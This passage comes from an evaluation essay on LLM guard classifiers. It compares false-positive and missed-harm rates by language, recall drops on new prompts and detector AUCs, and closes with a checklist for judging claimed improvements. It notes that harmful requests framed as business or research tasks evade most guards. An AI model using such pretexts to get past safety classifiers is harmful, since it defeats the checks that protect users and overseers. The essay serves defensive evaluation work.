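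Hard negatives from a new source could easily have the same effect in a guard model. After adding harmless security questions, for instance, a developer should check whether the guard flags role play, medical questions or text in code blocks more often than before. The developer should measure all of these rates at a single threshold, set on a realistic mix of traffic.

### Languages

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports much higher false-positive rates in some languages than on its main benchmarks, but language explains only part of the gap. The smaller model flags 4.3% of harmless prompts on the main benchmarks and 22.1% of harmless English prompts on the multilingual test, so the multilingual test's prompts must be much harder for it.

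The right comparison is with English on the same test:

| Language group | 0.8B model, false positives | 0.8B model, missed harm | 4B model, false positives | 4B model, missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
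| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the smaller model's false-positive rate is almost the same as for English. Astroware instead compares it with the 4.3% from the main benchmarks and concludes that over-refusal is about five times as high. For the Indic group, the rate is 46 points higher than for English, which is a serious failure by any comparison.

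The larger model improved on the smaller one in English, where it raised fewer false alarms without missing more harmful prompts. In the Indic group, it also raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful prompts. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, raising the smaller model's threshold until it flagged 60.7% of harmless prompts would have given a recall of about 91%, the same as the larger model's. The extra capacity may therefore have improved the boundary in English but only shifted the threshold in the Indic languages.

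The group labels also seem broader than the data behind them. The smaller model's overall false-positive rate of 23.9% exactly matches the average of the group rates, weighted by the number of languages each group has in PolyGuardPrompts. That benchmark contains one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. So the 68.5% is probably a rate for Hindi alone, and the guard's false-positive rates in Tamil, Bengali and Vietnamese remain unknown. There is no row for African languages, although they make up 8.4% of the training data. The two multilingual evaluations that Astroware cites as reassuring because both gave an F1 of 86.1 are very likely the same evaluation.

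### Unfamiliar prompts

Guard models can do much worse on attacks that differ from public benchmarks. Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts, many of which presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. Every guard did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

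Comparing accuracy on the two sets is unfair because more than a third of the public prompts are harmless and only 10 of the new ones are, so even a guard that allowed everything would score far lower on the new set. But the counts imply that Qwen3Guard caught over 80% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. This drop in recall is real and much larger than the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the new set.

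The cause is less certain. Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, since a professional pretext disguises a request better than most of the older jailbreaks. New prompts written in the style of the public ones would have helped to separate the two explanations. The new set also has only 10 harmless examples, too few to measure over-refusal reliably. Young argues that generalisation should be the main measure of a guard, but a small drop doesn't show that a guard is good, because one that does badly on both sets will also have a small drop.

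More recent work covers both kinds of error. Mishra and colleagues first tested detectors on held-out prompts from familiar sources, where Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 1.000 and the activation monitors had at least 0.998. They then tested requests reworded to look like the wrong class, and Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.811 and the linear probe to 0.809. A developer couldn't have used the first test to choose the better detector, because nearly all of them had perfect scores. They also cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which probes had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.69 on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic.

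Results can vary a lot even among established test sets. The next table gives error rates on five of them for the version of LR-Guard that Islam and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix.

| Test set | False positives | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.00% | 4.50% |
| ToxicChat | 5.34% | 9.39% |
| WildGuardMix | 6.08% | 13.40% |
| WildJailbreak | 9.05% | 3.30% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 40.11% | 5.95% |

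The false alarm rate is very low in the first row, but on Aegis 2.0 the guard flags 40% of harmless prompts. This may be partly a disagreement over policy, since benchmark labels are often debatable and each dataset has its own rules. A version of LR-Guard trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged 16.46% of the same harmless prompts and missed 9.74% of the harmful ones. A developer should read a sample of such errors before deciding whether to fix the guard or the labels.

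Testing on unfamiliar data can also show benefits that don't appear on familiar data. Arbiter's training includes a small contrastive term, which pulls the representation of its final deliberation towards that of the correct case and away from that of the opposing case. A related term ties the deliberation to the guard's explanation of unsafe prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports F1 with and without both terms for guards trained on three datasets. With the terms, F1 was lower in two of the three tests on familiar data, and the average across all three was 0.6 points lower. F1 was higher in five of the six tests on unfamiliar data, by an average of 1.5 points.

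This is only mildly encouraging for contrastive training. The scores don't match Arbiter's three-seed averages, so each comparison probably comes from one training run, and F1 alone can't rule out a shift in the threshold. The loss terms also compare pieces of reasoning about one prompt rather than a harmful request with its harmless look-alike.

### Checking a claimed improvement

Reused test prompts or an unmatched comparison can invalidate a claim that the boundary has improved. Weak results on some languages or kinds of prompt may only limit where the claim applies.

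1. Do the old and new classifiers differ only in the method under test, with the same base model and equal amounts of training data?
2. Did the developers keep every version of each concept on one side of the split, and did they avoid using the test set to choose between models?
3. Does the new classifier have higher recall at the same false-positive rate, using a threshold chosen on other data?
4. Does it get more matched pairs right, or does it just flag more or fewer of them as a whole?
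5. Are there separate error rates for ordinary traffic, look-alikes and disguised harm, and did any of them get worse?
6. How many prompts account for the gain, and does it hold up in a paired test and a second training run?
7. Do harmless prompts with jailbreak framing, unusual formats or other languages still pass at the same threshold?
8. Does the gain appear on prompts from a source that neither classifier trained on, with enough harmless examples to measure false alarms?
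9. Has anyone read the remaining errors to see whether the label or the classifier was wrong?
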